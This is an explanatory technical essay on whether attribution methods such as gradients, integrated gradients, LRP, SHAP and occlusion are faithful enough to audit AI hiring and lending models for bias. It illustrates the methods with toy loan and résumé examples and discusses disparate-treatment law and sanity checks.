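# Are attribution-based explanations faithful enough to audit AI models for bias?

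## What would an attribution have to show to be evidence of bias?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution scores each input feature or word by how much it contributed to that output, and software often displays the scores as a heat map, with the darkest colour on the words that counted most. The methods matter for auditing because employers, lenders and courts use models to produce value-laden outputs, which judge or rank people or conduct, such as hiring scores, risk ratings, toxicity labels on comments and moral verdicts. If such a model discriminates, an attribution seems the natural place to look for the reason.

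The main alternative is a behavioral audit, which tests a model by its outputs alone. The auditor either varies the inputs and checks how the outputs change, or compares outcomes across groups of real cases.

People have good reason to want explanations. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warned that AI hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

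Suppose an investigator has access to a model that scored a rejected applicant, and an attribution method has coloured the word "women's" (from "women's rugby team") dark red on her résumé. Taken at face value, the colour would mean that the word lowered her score. This is evidence of bias only if the word did lower her score and that effect bears on the question under investigation.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

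Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

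Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heat-map generator that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because they could tell from a sensible-looking heat-map that the output was correct. Yet the colouring would have nothing to do with how the model reached that output. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance shows that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement should be kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, because anyone who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

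For example, an investigator who already suspects sex bias will find a dark red "women's" in the résumé very convincing, whether or not the method coloured the word by accident.

Researchers can't directly observe what a large model relied on, so they test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how much the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

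### Three questions under one word

Even a perfectly faithful highlight helps only if it answers the auditor's question, and "is this model biased?" can mean at least three things:

- Does the model use a protected attribute directly? A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids certain decisions to rest.
- Does the model use a proxy, that is, a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute?
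- Do outcomes or error rates differ between groups? Such a difference is a group disparity.

To claim that a model uses a protected attribute directly is to make a causal claim. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, suggests testing this by changing the protected attribute, holding everything else equal, and seeing whether the outcome changes. For proxy use, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires that an input be associated with the protected attribute and influence the output. A table of decisions by group is enough to show a group disparity, even if the auditor doesn't know the cause.

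US law divides discrimination claims along roughly these lines, into disparate treatment and disparate impact. According to the EEOC's *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), part of the agency's compliance manual, disparate treatment occurs when a protected trait is a motivating factor in how an employer treats someone. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy has a significant negative effect on a protected group, and the policy either lacks a job-related justification or has a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

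Direct use of a protected attribute suggests disparate treatment, and a disparity between groups suggests disparate impact. The use of a proxy can fall under either. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports a proposal by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz to count proxy discrimination as disparate treatment if it is intentional and as disparate impact if it is not.

A model's use of a protected attribute and a disparity in its outcomes correspond only loosely to the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that equating disparate treatment with "the model uses the attribute" is highly contestable, because disparate treatment turns on discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have. If an attribution correctly showed that a model uses sex, it would be evidence of how the model works, and a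 lawyer would still have to connect that to somebody's intent. A disparity is only the start of a disparate impact case, because the employer can still defend the policy as necessary to the business.

Federal regulators in the US have also been retreating from disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the main credit discrimination statute does not cover it. The rule still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended its enforcement. The EEOC was reportedly dropping such investigations by December 2025, according to Smith (2025), in *Compliance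 Roundup*, although the employment statute still prohibits disparate impact. Questions about what caused a decision therefore matter more for these agencies, and an auditor would use an attribution to try to answer them.

### Two loan models

A toy example shows what each kind of evidence can pick up. A lender scores applicants, and a higher score is better. Every applicant has an income, belongs to group *a* (0 or 1) and lives in postcode *z* (0 or 1). Of the people in group 1, 90% live in postcode 1. Of the people in group 0, 10% do. The lender might be running either of two models:

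- Model A: score = income − *a*
- Model B: score = income − *z*

Model A subtracts a point from everyone in group 1. Model B does not use group but subtracts a point from everyone in postcode 1, which lowers the average score by 0.9 points in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0.

| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups at equal income | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Change in score when only *a* goes from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0 |
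| Change in score when only *z* goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correct attribution for an applicant with *a* = 1 and *z* = 1 | −1 on group | −1 on postcode |

Comparing outcomes exposes a disparity under both models but does not tell them apart. The auditor can't use the difference between their gaps, 1.0 and 0.8, without knowing how large the penalties are. If model B's postcode penalty were 1.25 points, its gap would be 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0, the same as model A's. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) make the general point in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures of disparity cannot by themselves distinguish the causal mechanisms behind it, even with unlimited data. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where an analysis from the 1970s found a 14% difference in admission rates in favour of men. That figure doesn't show how much of the difference came from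 the applicant's sex directly and how much from men and women applying to different departments.

An auditor who has the postcodes can do better by comparing the groups within each postcode. There the gap stays at 1.0 under model A and falls to zero under model B. This works because the toy lender uses only one other input and the auditor knows which one to hold fixed.

A model can also use group membership directly without producing a gap in average outcomes. Suppose model A also gave a bonus of 1.25 points for living in postcode 1. The bonus would be worth 1.125 points on average to group 1 and 0.125 to group 0, and this one-point difference would exactly cancel the penalty. The average gap would be zero, but every member of group 1 would still lose a point for belonging to it. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) use the term "procedural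 bias" for the wider problem, in which a model can pass the standard tests on its outputs while judging members of different groups by different reasoning.

An auditor can catch this by swapping *a* alone, as with model A, without a theory of how the model works internally. But the same swap misses the bias in model B, which the auditor can catch only by thinking to swap *z*. That choice is obvious with two inputs, but much less obvious with a résumé of several hundred words, any of which might carry information about the applicant's sex or race. I think this difficulty is the best argument for attributions.

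 A heat-map offers a ranked list of suspects from a single file, and the auditor can then test them one by one.

A correct attribution would distinguish the two models. It would attribute the lost point to the group in model A and to the postcode in model B, relative to a reference applicant with *a* = 0 and *z* = 0. If a method attributed the point to the wrong feature, an auditor relying on it would clear model A's lender of using the group directly, or accuse model B's lender of using a characteristic that its model does not use.

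Even the correct scores leave out a lot. Under model B, a group 0 applicant who lives in postcode 1 gets exactly the same heat-map as a group 1 neighbour with the same income. Neither file contains the 90% and 10% figures that make the postcode a proxy, so the auditor has to get them from population data. The size of the group disparity is also missing. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods*, El-Sharif (2022) argues in the context of European law that explanations computed after the fact are not designed to show whether outcomes are equal, and cannot faithfully demonstrate that discrimination is absent.

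It also matters why the postcode predicts missed payments. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets out competing definitions of a proxy. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, an input is a proxy only if its predictive power comes from a causal link between the protected characteristic and the outcome. If people in postcode 1 miss payments because a local factory closed, and group membership has nothing to do with it, model B's use of the postcode would not meet that definition. No score computed from the model can establish why people miss payments, because that depends on facts about the town.

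Both toy models are also unusually easy cases for attributions, because their inputs contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-maps assume this independence. The assumption fails for a model with score = income − *a* × *z*. This model penalises only group 1 applicants in postcode 1, so a heat-map has to split the penalty between two inputs, although neither produces it alone.

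Text is harder to test in practice because a résumé has no column for *a*. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) instead list sensitive tokens, which are words or parts of words that name or signal a person's group. Replacing these with another group's tokens gives a paired test, which compares the model's outputs for two inputs that differ only in the group signal. Individual unfairness is the change in output for that one case. When there are several other groups, Wang and colleagues compare the original output with the average over the swapped versions. In the loan example, individual unfairness is 1 under model A and 0 under model B.

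### When the scores are right and people still miss the bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested models similar to A and B with real people. They took about 14,000 loans from the lending website Prosper, added an invented gender for each borrower, and skewed the data so that women more often repaid late. One version of the model saw gender. The other saw the borrower's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Both were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs, so the researchers could read each input's contribution directly from the weights, leaving little doubt that the explanations were faithful.

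The 350 participants, recruited online, judged whether borrowers would repay on time. Those who saw explanations were better at noticing unfairness when gender itself appeared in the chart. When the bias came through the university, explanations did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was. In both conditions, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, and their decisions became less equal. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions.

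In the university condition, participants recognised the unfairness more often and accepted more women when the explanations came with information about the model's bias and how proxies work. In some cases, the researchers also told them the actual link between each college and gender. The participants were not trained auditors, who might have spotted a women's college unprompted. Still, they lacked the association between proxy and group, which is also missing from model B's heat-map.

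### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be faithful on every input, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They asked for a graded standard under which researchers could call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". A method might be faithful enough for only some models and tasks, or only for certain kinds of input.

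For an audit, attribution scores must be accurate enough on the auditor's specific question to justify acting on them, and their error rates must be known. A method could be good at finding the words that mattered to a hiring score but poor at distinguishing sex from a proxy for sex, which is the distinction an auditor needs to tell model A from model B.

Error rates matter because even a method that sounds accurate can be wrong in half the cases it flags. If the applicant's group lowered the score in 100 of 1,000 rejected applications, a method that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. Such a flag is a decent reason to run a paired test on that application, but a poor reason to accuse an employer. The method would be more useful for deciding which applications can wait, since only 10 of the 820 unflagged ones are misses,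 provided that biased decisions are as rare as in this example.

Researchers can measure these rates only by testing the method on cases where they already know the answer, either because they built the bias into the model or because a behavioral test has measured it.

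## How do gradient and relevance methods score the inputs?

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same file and both be correct, because they measure different things. An auditor therefore needs to know what a given heat map measures.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Relevance methods divide the output among the inputs, working backwards through the network. Both need access to the model's internals. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP only need to run the model on altered inputs, so an auditor can use them on a vendor's model without that access.

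### Gradients

The gradient for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f(x) is the model's output on an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. It is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. Standard software computes it for all the features in one backward pass through the network.

In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gradient for each input is its weight. In model A, the lender's formula income − *a*, the gradient for group membership is −1 for every applicant, including those in group 0, whose scores the group term did not lower. The gradient therefore describes how the model treats group membership in general, not how much membership changed a particular applicant's score.

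Input times gradient, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, comes closer to that. It gives −1 to an applicant in group 1 and 0 to an applicant in group 0. In a deep network it is only an estimate, because it assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way down to zero.

The assumption fails wherever the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) described the same problem and proposed DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. *Learning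 Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains that this difference can carry information even where the gradient is zero.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, and can swing sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad averages them over N copies of the input, each with a little random noise δₙ added:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + δₙ)/∂xᵢ

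A squared variant of SmoothGrad squares each gradient before averaging. If two noisy copies give gradients of +2 and −2, SmoothGrad gives 0 and the squared variant gives 4. The squared variant therefore registers features whose gradients change sign between nearby inputs, but its scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Each squared score equals the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the variance of the gradients. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists that variance as a separate method, VarGrad.

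### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i as α goes from 0 to 1, and the term in front is how far the feature moved from its baseline. In the example where the output levels off, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so x scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

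The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they recommend checking this. The check can detect numerical errors, but many other ways of dividing the output among the inputs would also pass it.

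The choice of baseline affects every score, because each score is a comparison with it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. For images they use a black image, and for text they replace each word's vector with zeros. They argue that zero vectors work, even though no real text produces them, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

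In a table of personal data, zero rarely means that something is absent. Suppose the lender had coded the penalised group as 0 and the other group as 1, so that model A became score = income − 1 + *a*. Every applicant would get the same score as before. But with an all-zero baseline, a penalised applicant's group would now equal the baseline, so the term (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and the attribution to group would both be zero. The heat-map would show no effect of group for the applicants who lost a point because of it, and a bonus of +1 for everyone else.

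Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with images, where a black baseline leaves black objects without highlights. Expected gradients is one remedy, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from a chosen distribution. If half the baselines came from each group, the penalised applicant would score −0.5 on group and the other applicant +0.5.

Neither figure equals the one point that the applicant actually lost. To get that, the auditor can use an otherwise identical applicant from the other group as the baseline. Only one feature then differs, so by completeness it receives the whole difference in score. A paired test gives the same result with less computation, by subtracting one applicant's score from the other's.

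Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method still depends on assumptions, because such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. If methods can average over several paths, Shapley values meet the same requirements and can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

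### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the output as a fixed amount to share out. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the input and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Pick the output to explain and set its relevance equal to its value. This is usually the logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, according to how much each contributed.
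4. Add up what each lower neuron receives, and repeat until the relevance reaches the inputs.

The simplest rule for the third step is the epsilon rule. Neuron j adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the constants absorb. This is LRP's conservation property.

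The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α × (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β × (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁻] × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here (·)⁺ keeps only positive contributions and (·)⁻ only negative ones. A third option, the gamma rule, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. Researchers use it to reduce noise, mostly in image models.

For example, take a single neuron that scores a résumé. The word "captain" contributes +3 and "women's" contributes −1, so the score is 2.

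| Rule | "captain" | "women's" |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | +3 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | −2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | +2 | 0 |

The scores in every row add up to 2, so all the rules satisfy conservation and it can't be used to choose between them. But the penalty on "women's" ranges from two points to none, depending on the rule. With β = 0, the heat-map shows no penalty, and the scores may also fail to reflect the network's later layers. An audit report that says only "we used LRP" therefore omits the choice of rule and β, which can determine whether a penalty appears at all.

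*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as input times gradient in ReLU networks without additive constants. The rule therefore has the same problem with saturation in these networks.

### Why transformers needed new rules

Today's language models are transformers, which process text largely through attention. Each attention layer updates the vector for a word using a weighted sum of information from other words. The model computes the weights from the text, using a function called softmax that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers adding up to 1. But the standard LRP rules assume fixed weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives new rules for the operations where this assumption does not hold.

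Softmax is hard to handle because it gives a positive output even when all its inputs are zero. Some earlier versions of LRP still passed all of the relevance back to the inputs, including those equal to zero. The next step down then divided by something close to zero, which produced scores with magnitudes around 10¹⁵ on a question about Mount Everest. AttnLRP instead assigns part of the relevance to a hidden constant, and its scores on the same question lay between −4 and 4. If sᵢ is the softmax output for input xᵢ, the rule is Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(out)).

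The weighted sum multiplies the attention weights by the vectors they weight, and both depend on the text. Applying the epsilon rule to each would count the same relevance twice, so AttnLRP assigns half to each.

Normalization layers cause a different problem. They divide a word's vector by a measure of its own size or spread, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. A rule based on the local slope therefore assigns the vector almost no relevance, and nearly all the relevance goes to a constant. The solution, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to treat the divisor as a fixed number and pass the relevance straight through.

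Ali and colleagues also treated the attention weights as fixed. That keeps the scores stable, but a word's score then leaves out its effect on the attention given to other words. If "women's" lowered an applicant's score by drawing attention away from "captain", this version of LRP would not include that effect in the score for "women's". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of a transformer.

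The transformer version can take very little code. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses it as the input times a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass with altered rules at certain layers. Supporting new models is harder. According to Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, AttnLRP's software needs a custom copy of each model it supports. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication. Rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 computation steps in 15 architectures.

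Applying a method this general still requires choosing how to divide relevance. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms were +3 for "captain" and −1 for "women's", the total of 2 would be split into +1.5 and +0.5. "Women's" would then appear to have raised the applicant's score, although it lowered it by 1.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

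Occlusion masks one input, runs the model again and records the change in output. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in the fitted sum are the scores.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a set F of n features, and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present, feature i scores

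φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what feature i adds. Twenty features already have about a million combinations, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample them. Occlusion takes much less computation but still needs an extra run for every word, whereas LRP needs only a forward and a backward pass, however long the résumé is.

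All three methods require a baseline, which defines what it means for an input to be absent. Deleting a word, replacing it with a blank token, and replacing it with a typical word are different baselines and can give different scores.

### One résumé, two cues

Suppose a résumé mentions a women's rugby team (c₁ = 1) and a women's college (c₂ = 1), and the model subtracts a penalty of min(1, c₁ + c₂) from the applicant's score. Either cue alone triggers the full penalty, and the other adds nothing. The calculations below explain the penalty, not the applicant's score, so a positive attribution score means that the cue hurt the applicant.

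At c₁ = c₂ = 1, the sum is 2, which is past the point where the penalty levels off. Changing either cue slightly doesn't affect the penalty, so both gradients are 0, and so is input times gradient. Occlusion also gives 0 for each cue, because masking one leaves the penalty at min(1, 1) = 1.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline with neither cue and raises both together. When both are at level α, the penalty is min(1, 2α). Each cue's gradient is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so each cue scores 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue adds 1 to the penalty and the second adds 0, so each cue again scores 0.5.

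| Method | Rugby team | College | What the number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a slight change in this cue alone change the penalty? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Would the penalty change if only this cue disappeared? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | If both cues grew from nothing together, how much of the penalty would come from each? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this cue add on average, over both orders of adding them? |
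| Removing both cues | 1 (joint) | 1 (joint) | What did the two cues cost the applicant together? |

Although all of these numbers are correct, an auditor who saw only the gradients or the occlusion scores would conclude that the model ignores gendered words, even though they lower this applicant's score by a full point. The scores of 0.5 do reveal the problem, but the auditor has to add them up to get the full penalty. They don't match the effect of any edit to the résumé, because deleting a cue changes the penalty by either 0 or 1. Behavioral audits can miss the penalty too. A paired test that changed the rugby team but not the college would find no difference.

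The scores here also depend on each method's settings. SmoothGrad gives each cue a score of about 0.0002 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 0.24 if the standard deviation is 1. LIME gives each cue 0.5 if it weights all four combinations of cues equally, but its scores approach zero as it gives less weight to the copy with neither cue, which is least like the original.

LRP's scores can depend on how the network computes the penalty. With s = c₁ + c₂, a network could compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − s) or as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), with identical results for every résumé. The epsilon rule gives both cues 0 in either case and assigns the whole point to a constant. The alpha-beta rule with β = 0 gives each cue 0 in the first network but 0.5 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason, arguing that models with identical outputs should get identical attributions,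 a requirement called implementation invariance. If a method met this requirement, an auditor would get the same heat-maps for two employers whose models give each applicant the same score.

Occlusion can also err in the opposite direction. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a case in which the output is 1 only if both features are present. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2. The loan model that penalises only group 1 applicants in postcode 1 works this way. Occlusion would report a one-point penalty for group and another for postcode, although the applicant lost only one point. Shapley values would again give each feature half a point.

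### From a word vector to one colour

A language model turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gradient methods produce a score for each number. Software then has to combine these scores into one per token before the auditor sees a heat-map. Two common ways to combine the scores are to take their signed mean (the ordinary average) or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

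Here are three tokens with made-up scores on four dimensions:

| Token | Scores | Signed mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | −3, +1, −2, 0 | −1 | 3.74 |
| "captain" | +3, −1, +2, 0 | +1 | 3.74 |
| "Leeds" | +3, −3, +2, −2 | 0 | 5.10 |

The signed mean shows that "women's" lowered the score and "captain" raised it. The L2 norm gives both words the same colour and "Leeds" a darker one, even though the positive and negative scores for "Leeds" cancel out.

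Whether the signed mean or the L2 norm makes more sense depends on the method. For integrated gradients, the sum over a token's dimensions is that token's share of the total change in output, and the signed mean is that sum divided by the number of dimensions. The L2 norm has no such relation to the total. For plain gradients, the L2 norm is easier to interpret because it is the maximum rate at which a small change to the word's vector could change the output. The signed mean of a plain gradient reflects how the output changes if every dimension rises by the same small amount, which doesn't correspond to any change of wording.

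Wang and colleagues observe in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* that a signed mean depends on correctly determining the direction of each token's contribution, a difficulty that the L2 norm avoids. But if "women's" appears dark in a heat-map of L2 scores, the auditor learns only that the output is sensitive to the word, and would need a paired test to find out whether it hurt or helped the applicant. Signed scores can also lose their signs when displayed, because some heat-maps plot only absolute values.

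Résumés often contain several sensitive tokens, so an auditor who wants one number per résumé also has to combine the tokens' scores. Wang and colleagues used the score with the largest absolute value and saw similar results with the sum or the average. On the two-cue résumé, though, the largest integrated-gradients score is 0.5, half of the drop the two cues together cause in the applicant's result.

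### What a language model's scores explain

An attribution explains a single number. For a classifier, that number is usually the probability or logit of a class, such as "toxic". A language model produces text, so the auditor has to choose which number to explain. If the prompt asks whether to interview a candidate and the model must answer "yes" or "no", the natural choice is the probability or logit of "yes" as the next token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) traces the logit of one target token back to the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) starts AttnLRP at the logit of the generated token, then sums the relevance over groups of input tokens, such as those from an image. An auditor could sum the relevance of the sensitive tokens in the same way.

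Attributing the logit instead of the probability can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no" to interviewing an applicant, with logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then 73%. If adding the word "women's" raises the logits to 3 for "yes" and 4 for "no", the probability of "yes" falls to 27%. An attribution of the "yes" logit would score the word as helping the applicant, even though it made rejection the more likely outcome. Attributing the difference between the two logits avoids this.

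Probabilities have a drawback too, because they saturate. With two possible answers, the slope of the probability with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Gradients of the probability therefore shrink on the most confident decisions, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to explain.

Auditors who can see only the model's text face another difficulty, because most systems pick their words partly at random. Naudot and colleagues show that if the model gives different answers to the same altered prompt, Shapley values may not add up to the total change. Reusing the first answer to each prompt restores this property, but the scores then explain only one set of random answers.

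Many systems now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the final answer. Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning models and step-by-step prompting from their experiments because the scores went mainly to the intermediate reasoning and not to the original text. If a model reviews a résumé this way, the highest-scoring words might be its own remark that the candidate "lacks leadership experience". The auditor would still have to work out which words on the résumé led to that remark.

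## Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold whatever it has learned about men and women. If a heat-map would look the same with random weights, it can't show why the trained model marked an applicant down. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to build two tests, which they called sanity checks. Both keep the input fixed and change the model.

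### Random weights

The first test works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for one input on the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the attribution again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They randomized the network in 17 stages. They also used two smaller kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

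They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The remaining two measured visual resemblance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images, and the last measure compares the directions of their edges.

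Plain gradients changed when the model's weights changed. GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network to draw a coarse map of the important regions, also changed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together. In one example, a network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

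Part of that failure came from a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the Guided Backprop code that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. The method still fails without the bug, because the maps from their own code stayed the same when the last layer was random.

On the photographs, the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients and input times gradient fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several more stages of randomisation, and the maps still resembled the originals on measures that ignored signs or compared appearance. The equivalent for a résumé would be a heat-map that colours the same words as before but marks each one at random as having helped or hurt.

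### Shuffled labels

The second test changes what the model learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. The network could do this only by memorising the examples, and it did no better than chance on new images.

To run this test on a hiring model, an auditor would train a second model on real résumés with the hire and reject decisions assigned at random. The second model could not learn the employer's preferences, so if its heat-maps matched the original model's, the original maps could not reflect those preferences either.

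The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM changed substantially in this test. Guided Backprop's scores changed somewhat but were still positive across most of the digit. With integrated gradients and input times gradient, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst who only looked at the maps could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

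### Why a meaningless map can look sensible

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain any prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heat-maps and found that some of them closely resembled it, especially those from Guided Backprop. The highlighted edges often fell on the object that the network had named, so someone who expects the network to have looked at a bird, for example, is likely to take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

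"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a network with a single convolutional layer to explain why edges show up even if the weights are random. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the neighbouring units are active. Across a patch of uniform sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

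Multiplying by the input is another source of false structure in integrated gradients and input times gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure was still visible in the result.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to how an earlier version of the work measured similarity. That version had reported rank correlations close to 1 on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the model's weights, and the shared zeros raise a rank correlation computed on absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, almost the same as the 0.42 they got by multiplying digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept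 the signs of the model's scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

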